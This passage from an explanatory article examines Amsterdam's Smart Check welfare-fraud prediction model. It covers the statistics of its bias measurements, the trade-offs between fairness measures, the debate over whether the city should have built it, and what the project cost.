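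Some of the reversal may have been chance. A relative difference of 22% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were wrongly flagged. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would be only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but the gap would be 2.8 standard errors and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

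The evidence does not show which explanation is right. European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists sent code to officials, who ran it and returned totals for each group, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists had to trust those totals, although they saw no sign of tampering. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding would explain, though they supported the same conclusions. The totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not use them to test de Zwart's worry about migrant women. In a better pilot, caseworkers would have screened a random sample of applications without seeing the model's scores, and everyone in the sample would then have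 been investigated.

### Whether fixing one measure must worsen another

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's difficulty to a game of "whack a mole", in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, and says this is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. But better information can improve several measures at once, as the tax office example showed.

In Amsterdam, halving the first model's wrongful flags in each group while keeping all its correct ones would have shrunk all four gaps:

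| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap with half the wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

The city faced a trade-off because reweighting gave the model no better information. To equalise the false positive share with the same information, a model has to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants or more Dutch ones. Dropping the least suspicious non-Dutch cases makes the remaining flags on that group more reliable, while adding less suspicious Dutch cases makes the flags on Dutch applicants less reliable. Flags on Dutch applicants were already less reliable, so either change widens the gap in false discovery rates. Either change also brings the shares of each group that the model flags closer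 together, so two of the measures can improve at the same time.

### Whether the city should have built it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. He accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but did not think this was a reason to scrap it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

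Others thought that no version of the model would have been acceptable. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop in March 2022, before the first test results. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing every applicant's data was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. De Zwart advised the city in November 2023 that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. In June 2026 the human rights group Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling. In *Amnesty International*, a Dutch news report on the campaign, Van Trigt (2026) notes that there is little evidence that such algorithms work.

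The comparison with caseworkers is a good reason to correct their bias too, but it does not show that the model was worth having. Dutch law, as Weerts explains, allows a neutral-looking practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. No fairness measure can replace that judgement. On the journalists' account of the pilot, Smart Check would have been hard to justify, because it led to more investigations and was no better at choosing them. On the city's account, it would have been easier to justify, and neither account shows that every such model must fail.

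The people such a system would scrutinise may also judge its risks differently from everyone else. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain, who chose between slower decisions by officials and faster ones by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Smart Check only recommended investigations and left decisions to staff, so applicants might have objected to it less.

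The city spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary letter, and the city would need to equalise how often the algorithm missed people in each group who needed the money.
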